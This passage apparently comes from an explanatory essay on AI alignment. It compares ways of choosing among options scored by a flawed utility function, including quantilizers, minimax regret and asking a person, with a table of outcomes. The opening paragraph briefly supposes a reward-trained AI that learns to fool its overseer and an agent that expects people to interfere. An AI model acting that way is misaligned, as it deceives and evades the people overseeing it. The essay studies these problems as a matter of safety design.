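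Any coherent agent maximizes some utility function in the sense of the representation theorems, but a function that redescribes the child's choices isn't a score that the child looks for ways to raise. A more serious problem is that the two children behave identically until the second finds a way to fool the mother, so someone training an AI system by rewarding good behaviour may not know which kind they have produced. Avoiding maximization isn't enough either, because an agent that wants a fixed number of paperclips might still decide that people are likely to interfere.

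Turner's agent has values and uses them to judge plans. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further by exploring agents with no utility function, whereas quantilizers still use one to rank options.

### What each remedy gives up

Suppose 100,000 of the options from the quantilizer example are available. About ten are worth roughly −10, but their scores are 100 too high. The best of the others is worth about 4.4.

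| Method | True utility of the pick | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Draw at random | 0 | Nothing |
| Take the highest score | −8.5 | Nothing |
| Correct the scores | 4.4 | Knowing that scores near 90 are 100 too high |
| Minimize maximum regret | −8.5 | Keeping the possibility that the scores are right |
| Average over functions | 4.4 or −8.5 | Whether that possibility gets a probability below 13% |
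| Draw from the top 1% | 2.5 | Harmful options being rare in the base distribution |
| Show the person each option in order of score | 4.4 | The person recognizing about ten bad options in a row |

The two middle methods use two functions, one that leaves every score unchanged and one that subtracts 100 from the highest. Passing over the top option loses about 87 if the first function is right, while choosing it loses about 13 if the second is right, so minimizing maximum regret favours the top option. Turner's kind of agent has no row because its result depends on which options it happens to think of.

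In this example, asking the person gets the best result, and nobody has to understand the errors in advance. By Neth's measure of proxy loss, asking would be worth giving up as much as 13 units of utility. But a larger search leaves the person more options to review. Among a billion options, about 100,000 bad ones rank ahead of the first good one, too many for anyone to review. The person would have to notice what the first few have in common, such as the salt, and change the function to exclude the rest. Drawing from the top 1% still yields 2.5 on average, however many options there are.
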